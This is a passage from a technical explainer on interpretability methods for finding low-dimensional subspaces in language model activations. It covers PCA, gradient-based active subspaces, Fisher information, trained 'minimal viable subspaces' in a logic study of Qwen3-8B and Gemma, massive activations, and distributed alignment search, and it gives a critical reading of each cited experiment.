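The number of directions needed to hold most of the variance may differ from the number the network needs. In *Attention Layers Add Into Low-Dimensional Residual Subspaces*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) counted the directions needed to hold 99 per cent of the variance in activations from Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen3 models, using 10 million vectors for each type of activation. Attention outputs, the vectors that attention modules add to the residual stream, needed about 60 per cent of the directions. Multi-layer perceptron outputs and the residual stream itself needed over 90 per cent.

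An attention module joins the outputs of its heads into one vector z and multiplies it by an output matrix. The variance of the module's output along any direction is the product of how much z varies along the matching direction and how strongly the matrix scales that direction. Wang and colleagues found that, in the directions where the output varies least, the low variance came mainly from the matrix.

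The 60 per cent figure therefore describes the output of attention modules. It is calculated without the weights of later layers, so it would be the same even if those layers used only the lowest-variance directions. The remaining 1 per cent of the variance could still produce a behaviour, as the first coordinate does in the example above.

Measuring the effect on the model's loss gave a different number. In Llama-3.1-8B, keeping the top 39.1 per cent of directions in the attention output recovered 99 per cent of the loss, while multi-layer perceptron outputs needed 95.3 per cent of their directions and the residual stream needed 96.9 per cent. Here the variance count overstated how many directions the model needed, whereas in Lampinen and colleagues' network the top two components left out an entire feature. The loss figure also has limits, because it is a share of the increase in loss caused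 by setting the attention output to zero, and an average over ordinary text can hide a complete failure on a rare task.

### Output gradients and the active subspace

Gradients account for how the later layers use the activation. They are computed for a smooth score, such as a logit difference or the loss. If g is the score's gradient with respect to the activation, a small change δ in the activation changes the score by about g·δ. The model's final answer can't serve as the score because almost every small change in the activation leaves it the same.

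Averaging g over inputs would lose information, since a direction that raises the score on half the inputs and lowers it on the rest could average to zero. Gradient methods therefore average the outer product of g with itself:

C = E[g gᵀ].

For a direction u of length 1, uᵀCu is the mean squared slope of the score along u. The top k eigenvectors of C are the k orthogonal directions with the largest total mean squared slope, and the subspace they span is called the active subspace. In the example h = (a, b, 10c), suppose the score is the first coordinate. Its gradient is (1, 0, 0) on every input, so C has one nonzero eigenvalue, and the corresponding eigenvector, (1, 0, 0), is the direction that determines the answer.

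*Active Subspace of Neural Networks* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) contrasts the two approaches using the score x₁ − x₂ − 1, with inputs spread evenly over a unit square. The active direction is (1, −1)/√2. The paper's principal component is (1, 1)/√2, along which the score never changes. The paper computes this component without subtracting the mean, so it points from the origin towards the centre of the square. With the mean subtracted, the variance is 1/12 in every direction, so PCA gives no unique principal component.

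Active subspaces also come with an error bound. Suppose we keep the coordinates along the top r eigenvectors of C and predict the score by averaging it over the remaining coordinates. The mean squared error is then at most the sum of the remaining eigenvalues times a constant that depends on how the activations are distributed.

This bound doesn't guarantee that retaining the subspace will reproduce the network's behaviour. Averaging the score over the discarded part is different from setting the discarded part to its average. If the score is x² and x is equally likely to be 1 or −1, the average score is 1, but the score at the average x is 0. The bound also depends on the absolute size of the remaining eigenvalues, so it can be loose even when they make up a tiny share of the total.

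### The Fisher version

The Fisher information matrix measures how sensitive a language model's whole output distribution is to the activation. For one activation h it is

F = E[∇ log p(y|h) ∇ log p(y|h)ᵀ],

where the gradients are with respect to h and the average is over next tokens y drawn from the model's own predictions. A second average over prompts gives one matrix for the layer. For a small step δ, the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after is about

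½ δᵀFδ.

The top eigenvectors of F are therefore the directions in which a small push changes the predictions most. The subspace they span is the Fisher subspace.

Computing F exactly requires averaging over every possible next token. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) instead uses the gradient of the loss on the token that comes next in the text, which takes less compute. The resulting matrix is C with the loss as the score. It matches F up to scale for a fully trained model with unlimited data, but may differ on a finite sample.

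### ASNet, an early use

Cui and colleagues used active subspaces to shrink image classifiers. Their algorithm, ASNet, has five steps:

1. Cut the trained network at a chosen layer.
2. For each training image, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at the cut.
3. Estimate the top r eigenvectors of C from a running summary of the gradients, which avoids storing a matrix with one row and one column per neuron.
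4. Project the activation onto these directions and fit a quadratic polynomial that maps the r coordinates to the network's outputs.
5. Discard the original later layers and retrain what is left.

In VGG-19, a 19-layer image network, the method reduced four layers of 8,192 to 16,384 neurons to between 36 and 105 directions each, which held 95 per cent of the gradient measure. With the cut at the seventh layer and 50 directions, accuracy fell by 0.63 percentage points before retraining. The results were worse for ResNet-110, whose accuracy fell from 93.78 to about 90 per cent even after retraining. Cui and colleagues suggest that the reason is ResNet's residual connections, which transformers also have. If a layer computes x + f(x), its derivative is the identity matrix plus the derivative of f, so the gradient is less likely to have low rank.

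ASNet replaces the later layers with a polynomial, so it does not test sufficiency. Like a probe, it shows only that a new readout can recover the answer from a few coordinates.

### Combining activations with gradients

Multiplying the gradient g by ã, the activation minus its mean, accounts for how far activations move along a direction, which the gradient alone does not. The product ã·g is a first-order estimate of how much the activation's deviation from its mean contributes to the score. One can then look for the subspace that contains the most of this contribution.

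Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces*, use this idea to train small image classifiers that copy a large one on a few classes. Their score is the margin, the log of the ratio between the probabilities of the top class and the runner-up. Their subspace consists of the top eigenvectors of

E[ãgᵀ + gãᵀ] + (2/β) E[ããᵀ] + 2β E[ggᵀ].

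The first term measures the contribution to the margin, the second is the matrix used in PCA, and the third is the matrix C. β controls the balance between activations and gradients. It is set to the square root of the total activation variance divided by the total mean squared gradient, so that neither dominates just because of its units.

In the example h = (a, b, 10c), let the margin be the absolute value of the first coordinate. Its gradient is (1, 0, 0) when a is positive and (−1, 0, 0) when a is negative. The total variance is 102 and the total squared gradient is 1, so β is about 10.1. The combined matrix is diagonal, with entries of about 22.4, 0.2 and 19.8. At rank 1 the method narrowly selects the first coordinate, the only relevant one, and at rank 2 it adds the irrelevant third coordinate.

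An earlier version of the method used only the first term, whose matrix can have negative eigenvalues for directions that tend to reduce the margin. Chormai and colleagues tested this version on the image network ResNet18, using an ImageNet task of telling cat breeds apart. Accuracy levelled off as they kept more of the leading directions, and it returned to normal only when they included those with negative eigenvalues. The leading directions had favoured classes with large margins. With the two extra terms, no eigenvalue can be negative, and about 100 directions restored the original accuracy. This is direct evidence that the subspace is sufficient, though only for one layer and one task.

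The distillation results are weaker evidence for this choice of subspace. Students trained with the full method usually beat those trained with competing methods, sometimes by 10 points. But the method also differs from its competitors in other ways, and the authors tested what happened when they changed only the subspace:

| Task | Combined subspace | PCA | Random | Largest standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
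| CIFAR-100, vehicles | 94.7 | 94.3 | 94.6 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100, insects | 85.3 | 84.9 | 84.2 | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-100, people | 60.9 | 59.3 | 57.7 | 1.9 |
| ImageNet, wading birds | 96.8 | 96.5 | 96.0 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet, trucks | 89.1 | 88.9 | 86.3 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet, cats | 73.1 | 75.1 | 71.7 | 1.3 |

The numbers are the students' accuracy in per cent. The combined subspace beat PCA by less than 2 points on five tasks and lost by 2 on the sixth. Even random directions came close, perhaps because the students also learned from the large model's outputs. Not subtracting the student's mean activation lowered accuracy far more, from 60.9 to 47.7 per cent on the people task.

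### Bell's projection experiments

Bell tested gradient subspaces in language models. At the middle layer of each model, he computed the top 128 eigenvectors of the gradient matrix from passages of ordinary text. He then either kept or removed the subspace they span on held-out text, ran the remaining layers, and measured the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions.

| Model | Width | Texts used for the estimate | KL after retaining (nats) | KL after removing (nats) |
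|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 2,000 | 2.97 | 5.85 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1,280 | 2,000 | 4.03 | 6.82 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 2,000 | 4.26 | 7.01 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 2,048 | 2,000 | 3.05 | 0.006 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,048 | 2,000 | 3.77 | 0.013 |
| Phi-2 | 2,560 | 2,000 | 1.44 | 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 200 | 5.29 | 0.065 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5,120 | 200 | 10.54 | 0.201 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 5,120 | 200 | 8.85 | 0.058 |

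In the three largest models, retaining only the subspace shifted the predictions by 5 to 11 nats, while removing it shifted them by 0.06 to 0.20. For comparison, a uniform guess over Mistral's 32,000 tokens is at most 10.4 nats from the intact predictions. By these figures, the subspace is neither sufficient nor necessary for predicting ordinary text, even though its directions had the steepest gradients in the sample. In the GPT-2 models, removing the subspace shifted the predictions more than retaining only the subspace did.

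The GPT-2 result does not mean that the subspace was sufficient there. In GPT-2 Small, retaining it preserved the top prediction on only 20 per cent of texts. The reversal also depends on the rank:

| Rank in GPT-2 Small | KL after retaining | KL after removing | KL after retaining random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5.18 | 2.28 | 10.72 |
| 64 | 3.78 | 3.61 | 6.92 |
| 128 | 2.97 | 5.85 | 6.34 |
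| 256 | 2.23 | 8.74 | 8.11 |

At rank 32, removing the directions does less damage than keeping only them, as in the newer models. Rank 32 is about 4 per cent of GPT-2 Small's width, close to the 3 per cent that 128 directions make up in Mistral-7B. Much of the apparent reversal could therefore come from using the same rank in models of very different widths. But width cannot explain the size of the difference. GPT-2 XL is only somewhat narrower than TinyLlama, yet removing 128 directions does 7.01 nats of damage in GPT-2 XL and 0.006 in TinyLlama.

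In GPT-2 Small, retaining gradient directions worked better than retaining random ones at every rank, so the gradients identified something useful. Bell does not report this comparison for the large models. Removing 128 of Mistral's 4,096 directions leaves 97 per cent of them, while retaining only 128 discards 97 per cent. Many subspaces of that size might therefore show the same asymmetry between removal and retention, even if they were chosen without gradients.

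### Why a steep direction can be safe to delete

If the Fisher formula held for large changes, deleting the most sensitive directions should be costly. But it describes small steps, and deleting a component can be a large one. Suppose a score is

s = x + 0.1 sin(100y),

where x and y are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The slope along x is always 1. The slope along y swings between −10 and 10, with a mean square of about 50. The top eigenvector of C is therefore the y direction, with 98 per cent of the total. Yet setting y to zero changes the score by at most 0.1. Keeping y and setting x to zero leaves a score between −0.1 and 0.1 that is unrelated to x.

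This reproduces the pattern in the newer models and is consistent with the error bound for active subspaces. The discarded eigenvalue is only 2 per cent of the total, but it equals 1, the entire variance of x. Capturing a high share of the gradient energy (the sum of C's eigenvalues) therefore doesn't mean that the rest of the activation is unimportant.

The local formula can also underestimate the divergence. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and gives one of them a probability of 0.99. The logit difference is about 4.6, and the Fisher information along it is 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.0099. If an intervention flips the logit difference to −4.6, the formula predicts a divergence of 0.42 nats, but the true value is 4.5. The formula fails here because a confident model's predictions barely respond to small changes in the activation, even if they depend heavily on the activation as a whole.

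Bell acknowledges that the formula fails for these deletions and suggests that either later layers compensate for the missing component or training has made the model robust to changes along that particular component. The projection results don't distinguish between these explanations. Compensation is plausible partly because Bell works with the activation at the last token, where attention may restore what the deletion removed.

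### The missing mean and the unstable estimate

Bell's formulas replace h with UUᵀh (retention) or (I − UUᵀ)h (removal) without adding the mean back, so the reference activation is zero. This affects retention much more than removal. In Mistral-7B, retention sets 3,968 coordinates to zero and removal sets 128, so some of the 5.29 nats may come from losing the mean. Until the experiment is repeated with the mean restored, the retention figures are weak evidence that the subspace is insufficient.

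The removal result is safer to rely on. Bell also swapped activations between 25 pairs of texts in Mistral-7B, a test that needs no reference activation. Swapping only the component in the 128 gradient directions changed the predictions by just 0.03 nats. Swapping everything else moved the predictions most of the way to the other text's, to within 0.59 nats. This test still compares subspaces of very different sizes, 128 directions and 3,968.

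A more basic problem is that the 128 directions may not be the sensitive ones. For the three largest models, Bell estimated the gradient matrix from 200 texts. Each text contributes one gradient, so the matrix has a rank of at most 200, and the subspace can only contain directions in the span of those gradients. The top 128 eigenvectors would hold 64 per cent of the sample's gradient energy even if all 200 eigenvalues were equal, so Bell's reported figure of over 99 per cent for these models is less striking than it looks.

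Bell checked this by splitting 400 new texts into two halves and computing a subspace from each. Each subspace held about 99 per cent of the gradient energy in its own half, but in the other half it held only 6.7 per cent for Mistral-7B, 5.3 for Qwen3-14B and 6.2 for DeepSeek-R1-14B. A random subspace of rank 128 would hold about 3.1 per cent in Mistral and 2.5 per cent in the other two. On new text, the estimated directions were therefore only two to two and a half times as sensitive as random ones. That alone could explain why removing them had so little effect, even if later layers did not compensate.

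Three smaller recent models show the same asymmetry with 2,000 texts, so the small sample probably doesn't fully explain it. But 2,000 is below the width of all three models and above that of every GPT-2 model in the comparison. Bell concludes that identifying a fixed gradient subspace takes far more samples than the activation has dimensions. For Mistral-7B, that would mean tens of thousands of texts. The test would also need random subspaces of the same rank and a restored mean before the retention and removal figures could provide much evidence about gradient directions in particular.

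## Training a subspace to match the network's own outputs

PCA and gradient methods choose their directions before testing retention, so the directions can perform poorly on the test, as Bell's gradient subspaces did. Kean and Boix-Adsera's minimal viable subspace (MVS) method uses the retention test as the training objective. It adjusts the directions until retaining only those directions gives nearly the same output probabilities as the intact network.

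### The training loop

To search one layer at rank k, a researcher would:

1. Freeze the model's weights, so that training changes only the subspace.
2. Run the model on neutral text that appears in none of the tasks, and average the layer's activations over all token positions to get the reference activation m.
3. Create a matrix V with k columns and one row per coordinate of the activation, and factor it as V = UR. This is a QR decomposition, in which the columns of U are orthonormal and span the same subspace as the columns of V.
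4. Run each training prompt through the intact model, then run it again while retaining only the subspace spanned by U at every token position.
5. Compute the KL divergence between the two sets of next-token probabilities at the last position of the prompt.
6. Adjust V by gradient descent to lower the average divergence, recompute U, and repeat from step 4.

The researcher does this for several ranks, layers and random seeds, then measures recovery on held-out prompts. The minimal viable subspace at a layer is the one with the lowest rank that reaches the chosen level of recovery.

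The QR step keeps the columns of U at length 1 and at right angles to each other, so training can't lower the divergence by amplifying what the subspace contains. Suppose V has the columns (3, 4, 0) and (1, 1, 1). Dividing the first by its length gives (0.6, 0.8, 0), the first column of U. Subtracting from the second its component along that direction leaves (0.16, −0.12, 1), and rescaling this to length 1 gives the second column of U. If gradient descent changed U directly, a column could grow to length 1.1, and UUᵀ would then enlarge the component along that column by 21 per cent instead of copying it unchanged.

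Training uses the intact model's output probabilities as the target, so the researcher needs neither correct answers for the prompts nor a theory of which intermediate quantities the model computes. But any subspace that reproduces those probabilities satisfies the objective, whatever information it holds.

Whether training succeeded depended on V's starting values. When Kean and Boix-Adsera filled V with random numbers, the answers after training were no better than chance at most layers. Choosing random directions within the span of the top 2,048 principal components solved this at most layers, and training could still move V out of that span. This change is modest, because Qwen3-8B's activations have 4,096 coordinates and a fully random direction already has, on average, half its squared length within the top 2,048 components. Since such a small change could decide whether the search succeeded,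 there is reason to be wary of any single failed run.

### The logic study

Kean and Boix-Adsera applied the method to Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B, with both models answering at once instead of writing out their reasoning. Each of the 10,720 items gives a rule, a fact and a conclusion. The model replies 1 if the conclusion follows and 2 if it doesn't. For the rule "If the cube is little, then it is yellow", the four basic argument forms are:

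| Form | Fact | Conclusion | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | The cube is little | It is yellow | Yes |
| Denying the antecedent | The cube is not little | It is not yellow | No |
| Affirming the consequent | The cube is yellow | It is little | No |
| Modus tollens | The cube is not yellow | It is not little | Yes |

Four more forms use a rule that contains a negation. To answer, the model has to combine whether the fact contains "not" with which half of the rule the fact mentions.

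Two directions from layer 22 were enough for Qwen, and one direction from layer 21 was enough for Gemma. The phrasings held out for testing included rules that begin with "Whenever" or state that one set is a subset of another. Averaged over the two models, intact accuracy on the three test sets was 0.99, 0.97 and 0.97. With the subspace retained, accuracy was 0.99, 0.96 and 0.96, a recovery of about 0.98 or better. With the subspace removed, it was 0.51, 0.50 and 0.51.

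Kean and Boix-Adsera applied the removal formula to the U that the retention search had produced, without training it for removal. If the model had also held the same information in other directions, it could have passed the retention test and then lost nothing when they removed the subspace. The fall to chance is therefore a separate finding, and it makes redundancy at that layer unlikely.

### The control tasks

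The controls test other abilities, and in most of them the model again replies 1 or 2. For factual knowledge, it chooses between two answers to questions from 59 sources, 57 of them subjects in MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. For working memory, it picks which of two words appeared in a list of 8 or 48. For attention, it reads a colour word and a description of the ink the word is printed in, and identifies the ink colour, as in the Stroop test. In another attention test, it picks which of three digits differs from the other two. For arithmetic, it multiplies one-digit numbers and replies with the product.

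Removing the logic subspace left accuracy on factual knowledge, working memory, attention and arithmetic unchanged. Keeping only the logic subspace lowered accuracy on all of them to chance or below. Predictions on Wikipedia passages followed the same pattern.

As with Bell's subspaces, the result of keeping only these two directions is weak evidence, because factual recall would probably fail whichever two were kept. The result of removing them is more informative, because deleting two arbitrary directions from 4,096 should hardly affect anything, yet deleting these two eliminated one ability and left the others intact.

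Testing random subspaces of the same rank would confirm both expectations, but the main comparison is only between each logic subspace and the intact model. The failed random starts provide some of the missing evidence, because training from a random rank-2 subspace would seldom have stayed at chance level if many such subspaces preserved the answers. Kean and Boix-Adsera also leave for future work whether a few principal components, chosen for their effect on the task rather than their variance, would do as well as the trained directions. If they did, most of the training would be unnecessary.

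The average over factual sources can also hide large drops in accuracy on a few of them. Three of the 59 sources test logic: MMLU's formal logic and logical fallacies sets, and LogiQA, a set of reasoning questions. If accuracy on each fell by 30 points, the overall mean would fall by only about 1.5 points. Kean and Boix-Adsera kept these three sources out of all training and describe them as their sharpest test of generalisation, so their separate scores matter more than the mean.

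The claim of selectivity applies only to layers 22 and 21. In other layers, removing the subspace that suffices for logic can also damage other tasks, so a replication should choose layers 22 and 21 in advance.

### Multi-step deduction

In the deduction task with invented categories, the model is given statements such as "all blints are snicks" and "Hannah is a blint", and must answer whether Hannah is a snick. Some items require two or three such steps, and the useful rules are mixed with irrelevant ones. Both interventions impaired performance, so the logic subspace was necessary for this task but not sufficient.

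This would be expected if longer deductions use the same directions as single inferences plus others that keep track of the chain. Work on related problems makes that explanation plausible. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied Qwen3-8B and three other models on problems that assign truth values to letters and ask for the value of an expression. On two-step problems, the tokens that stated the facts still influenced the answer in late layers. A model that still has to retrieve facts after layer 22 would perform worse if only two directions were kept there.

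The two tasks may share a signal for "correct" without sharing any deductive steps, which could be a less interesting explanation for the removal result. The deduction task uses 1 for true and 2 for false, and the syllogism task uses 1 for valid and 2 for invalid.

### The answer-label test

Since most of the tasks use the digits 1 and 2, a subspace might hold only what the model needs to produce those digits. To check, Kean and Boix-Adsera gave the models the same two-choice MMLU questions twice, once with the options labelled 1 and 2 and once with A and B. The intact models did about equally well either way. Qwen scored 0.805 with digits and 0.799 with letters, and Gemma scored 0.851 and 0.857.

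At the last layer searched in Qwen, removing the rank-2 logic subspace reduced accuracy with digit answers to 0 per cent and left accuracy with letter answers unaffected. A model that lost the answer but kept the format would be right about half the time, so a score of zero suggests that Qwen had stopped replying with 1 or 2 at all. The subspace preserved syllogism accuracy, so it passed the sufficiency test, but it supplied an output channel shared with other tasks.

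The results at Gemma's last searched layer were less clear. Accuracy fell in all formats, and the difference between digits and letters was smaller. Kean and Boix-Adsera suggest that Gemma may have a more abstract output channel that serves several formats, but general damage to the model's last stages could produce the same scores.

The subspaces at layers 22 and 21 are not channels of this kind, because removing them left accuracy on the 1-or-2 version of MMLU intact. Without the relabelled questions, syllogism accuracy alone would not have shown that the late subspace was different. The test takes little compute and is worth running on any subspace found with a forced-choice task.

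### Why training stalled at ln 2

In Qwen, ordinary training failed at layers 6 to 14 at every rank tested. The KL divergence stayed near ln 2, the coin-flip value discussed earlier.

To see why, suppose the intact model is certain of its answers, which are "1" on half the prompts and "2" on the rest. If the retained directions hold nothing about the particular argument, the model has to give "1" the same probability q on every prompt. For a certain target, the KL divergence is minus the logarithm of the probability given to that target, so the average over prompts is

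−½ ln q − ½ ln(1 − q).

This is smallest at q = ½, where it equals ln 2, or 0.693 nats. When the intact model is slightly unsure, the value at q = ½ is ln 2 minus the entropy of the model's answer distribution. At 99.7 per cent confidence, that is about 0.67 nats, which is where training stalled at layer 6. Training that stops here has found directions that restore the answer format, but none that distinguish valid arguments from invalid ones.

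Kean and Boix-Adsera linked the failure to coordinate 2276 of the residual stream, which becomes very large at layer 6 and from then on accounts for 99.98 per cent of the variance around the reference activation. The variance along the top principal component is 21.6 times that along the second at layer 2, and about 85,000 times at layer 6. Coordinate 233 is also large, at 830 times the size of the median coordinate. The first token of the text accounts for 56 per cent of the two coordinates' combined squared size, although first tokens make up only 1.2 per cent of positions.

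Such values are common in language models. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) named them and showed that they act as constants. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest is about 2,000, while the median activation is about 0.2, and it changes little from one input to the next. Setting four of these values to zero lowered average accuracy on five benchmarks from 68.95 to 36.75 per cent, but setting them to their averages left it at 68.94. Later layers direct much of their attention to the tokens that hold these values, and the model relies on this even though the values carry almost no information about the text.

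Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that massive activations in Qwen models emerge within a single layer. They place it at layer 7 in Qwen3-8B, which may be the layer that Kean and Boix-Adsera number 6. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, masking the largest coordinates of the first token, where the massive activations occur, lowered accuracy on the two-choice PIQA test from 80.3 to 49.2 per cent. This resembles the chance-level answers in the logic study. Masking randomly chosen coordinates of the same token also lowered accuracy, to 56.0 per cent, so the first token seems fragile in general.

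### How a mean can still remove a constant

Retention sets discarded coordinates to their values in the MVS reference activation, which is an average over all positions. Sun and colleagues found that setting massive activations to their means does no harm, but they averaged each one at its own position, so their finding doesn't establish that retention is safe here.

Suppose the first of 80 tokens has a value of 8,000 in the large coordinate and the other 79 have values near zero. If the subspace leaves this coordinate out, retention sets it to the mean over positions, 100, for every token. The first token then has one-eightieth of the value that later layers depend on, and every other token has a value that is far too large.

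Training could repair this by turning one direction of the subspace towards the large coordinate, but directions that point only partly that way introduce a new error. Let c be the cosine of the angle between a direction u and the coordinate's axis, and let the first token's activation exceed the mean by M along that axis. Keeping u restores c²M along the axis and adds an error of c√(1 − c²)M at right angles to it. In the example, where M is 7,900, a direction with c = 0.1 restores 79 of the missing 7,900 and adds an error of 786.

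A random direction in the span of the top 2,048 components starts with c at about 0.02. To reach c = 1, where the error disappears, gradient descent would have to pass through much worse mixtures. This may explain the stall, although Kean and Boix-Adsera report only that the large coordinates and the failure occur together.

Their remedy is to include the axes of the largest coordinates in the subspace from the start and train only the remaining directions, which are kept orthogonal to those axes. The fixed axes count towards the rank, so a rank-4 subspace with two fixed axes has two directions left to train. Fixing two axes reduced the divergence at layer 6 to 0.0034 nats, as mentioned earlier. Fixing only one left it at 0.26 nats, and fixing four or eight did not reduce it further.

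The required subspaces existed at ranks where training had failed. A loss near ln 2 at every rank is therefore a reason to suspect the optimiser, because if the subspace had too few directions, the loss would normally fall as the rank increased. Checking the ratio of the first two principal variances at each layer takes little time and would have revealed the problem before training.

The remedy also changes what the rank means. Massive activations barely depend on the input, so some directions in an early subspace may only keep the rest of the network working. Counting those directions as necessary for logic would overstate the rank of logic. A separate reference activation for the affected positions might restore the near-constant values without using up any directions.

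In later layers, the subspaces that reproduced the intact network's outputs overlapped with the large coordinates no more than expected by chance. Nearly all the variance at those layers was therefore irrelevant to the task. Where ordinary training worked, its results agreed with those of the version that used fixed axes.

### Large coordinates in other models and methods

Gemma-4-12B needed no such remedy. The ratio of its first two principal variances never exceeded 3.6 at any layer. Other models vary widely, as Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, found when they set massive activations to zero:

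| Model | Perplexity, intact | Perplexity, massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |

Even two Gemma models of different sizes from the same generation behave very differently, so researchers have to check each model. Replacing the values with their position-specific means was almost always harmless, consistent with the earlier result.

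The same coordinates cause problems for other methods. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions and reconstructs each activation from a few of them. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but missed 33 per cent of the variance outside the first principal component. The total was high because that component accounted for most of the variance. Their solution, which resembles fixing an axis, was to remove the first component, train on the remainder, and add the component back at the end.

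Ignoring the first token is simpler but doesn't always work. It reduced the first component's share of the variance from 97 to 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, but left it at 99.7 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B. In the logic study too, 44 per cent of the squared size of Qwen3-8B's large coordinates came from later tokens.

### Inference or finished verdict

Kean and Boix-Adsera interpret their results as evidence of a localised core machinery for logic, comparable to one in the human brain. The comparison draws on neuroscience by Hope Kean and Evelina Fedorenko. *Separating logic and language* (Michalowski, 2026) reports their finding that people with severely impaired language can still do well on tasks that require logical reasoning.

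The objective, however, only measures whether the outputs match. If the model has already determined by layer 22 whether the argument is valid, the simplest subspace that reproduces its outputs contains that verdict and nothing about how the model reached it. Results from both Qwen and Gemma suggest that training found this kind of subspace. In Qwen, a straight line separates valid from invalid arguments in the two retained coordinates. In Gemma, a single direction is enough, and one number at the last position can record a verdict but leaves little room for the premises.

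Separability alone would be weak evidence that the model's answer depends on these coordinates. Validity combines two properties, whether the fact affirms or denies something and which half of the rule it concerns. A model can have a direction for each property without having one for the combination, but a discussion under *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* suggests that directions for such combinations arise naturally when a model computes many things in overlapping directions. The model may therefore have a direction for validity without using it to answer. The retention and removal results are better evidence because they show that the answer depends on these coordinates.

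Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, provide independent evidence about Qwen3-8B at nearly the same depth. Their prompts state a rule such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat" and then give a number. They copied the whole activation at the last position from one prompt into another. Some of the source prompts reversed the two answer words, so that a true condition called for "cat". This let them tell whether a layer held the truth of the condition or the word to output.

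Around layers 23 to 27 of 36, the copied activation transferred the truth of the condition. In English, changing the condition changed the answer 99 per cent of the time, while reversing the words and leaving the condition true never did. The answer word itself transferred only from layer 30. Qwen can therefore hold a finished truth value at the last position shortly after layer 22, before turning it into a word. The experiment doesn't show that the logic subspace holds the same signal, because it copied full activations and because comparing a number with 5 is easier than judging a syllogism. For Gemma-3-4B, Thavarasa and Sukumar also found that patching along a learned truth direction produced 0.67 of the full effect, compared with 0.03 for a random direction of the same size.

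The logic study, where 1 always meant valid, would benefit from a test that keeps the old subspace but changes the instruction so that 1 means invalid. If the subspace encodes validity, and later layers still turn "valid" into "1" because the instruction no longer reaches them, accuracy should fall close to zero. If the subspace encodes the digit the model is about to give, accuracy should stay high. Accuracy near chance would mean that the subspace depends on the original wording in some other way.

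The verdict might also involve more than logic. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, computed a direction for validity by subtracting the average activation for arguments the model called invalid from the average for those it called valid. They did the same for statements the model called true or false. In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.48 to 0.64. The validity direction was much less similar to the directions for two unrelated yes-or-no judgements (−0.17 to 0.13).

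Adding the truth direction to activations in late layers changed the models' judgements of validity, and adding the validity direction changed their judgements of truth. A subspace found with syllogisms could therefore carry a general signal of correctness. The MMLU control doesn't rule this out, because the model chooses between two answers, which may not require a true-or-false judgement. Asking the model directly whether factual statements are true would be a more closely matched control. If removing the logic subspace also impaired that task, the subspace would not be specific to logic.

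In the paper's favour, plots of a rank-2 subspace in Gemma show clusters that match the argument forms, whereas a verdict alone would give only two groups. The subspace therefore contains some information about how the argument is built. However, one direction was enough to reproduce Gemma's answers, so Gemma may not use this information. The subspace also transfers to new phrasings and invented words, which shows that it is not tied to particular vocabulary, but a finished verdict would transfer equally well.

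Results from earlier layers better support the idea that a small subspace can carry the information the network uses to infer its answer. At layer 6 of Qwen, the subspace with two fixed axes reproduced the intact network's answers almost exactly. Chen and colleagues found that facts have most of their effect in early layers, logical expressions in middle layers and the final query in late layers, even when the facts came after the expressions. If the network processes syllogisms in a similar order, the verdict doesn't exist yet at layer 6, and later layers must compute it from what the subspace retains.

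However, this early subspace is unlikely to serve only logic. It includes the large coordinates on which much of the network depends, so removing it would probably impair every task. Logic separates cleanly from other abilities at layers 22 and 21, where the verdict is more likely to have been computed already. Even there, the removal result shows only that answers to syllogisms depend on directions that several other tasks don't need. The steps leading to those answers may take place in other directions. The retention result is also limited because later layers may respond to a restricted activation in a way they ordinarily wouldn't.

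## Training a subspace by swapping activations between inputs

The logic study did not establish whether its subspaces hold the model's final answer or the information the model uses to reach it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) can address such questions because it starts with a hypothesis about what a subspace contains. A researcher writes down an algorithm that the network might be using and picks one of its intermediate variables. Training then searches for a subspace where swapping the contents between two inputs changes the network's answer in the same way that swapping the variable's value would change the algorithm's answer.

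### A prompt pair worked by hand

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied an extended version of DAS to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Each prompt gave two limits and an item's price, and told Alpaca to say yes only if the price lay between the limits. An obvious algorithm checks whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper limit, and answers "yes" if both hold.

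Each training example combines two prompts. The network processes the base prompt, and the swapped component comes from its run on the source prompt. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the variable to swap is the first check:

| | Limits | Price | Above lower limit? | Below upper limit? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.50 to 7.50 | 1.50 | no | yes | no |
| Source | 3.50 to 8.50 | 9.50 | yes | no | no |
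| Base, with the first check from the source | 2.50 to 7.50 | 1.50 | yes | yes | **yes** |

The "yes" in the last row is the counterfactual answer. It comes from the algorithm, so the researcher knows it before running the network.

This pair is informative because both prompts have the answer "no". A subspace that held only the final answer would transfer "no" to the base run, where the two-check algorithm predicts "yes". The pair also separates the two-check algorithm from other algorithms that give the same answers on ordinary prompts. One such algorithm might store the midpoint of the range and compare the price's distance from it with half the width of the range. The base price is 4.50 from the source's midpoint of 6.00, which is more than the base's half-width of 2.50, so this algorithm predicts "no".

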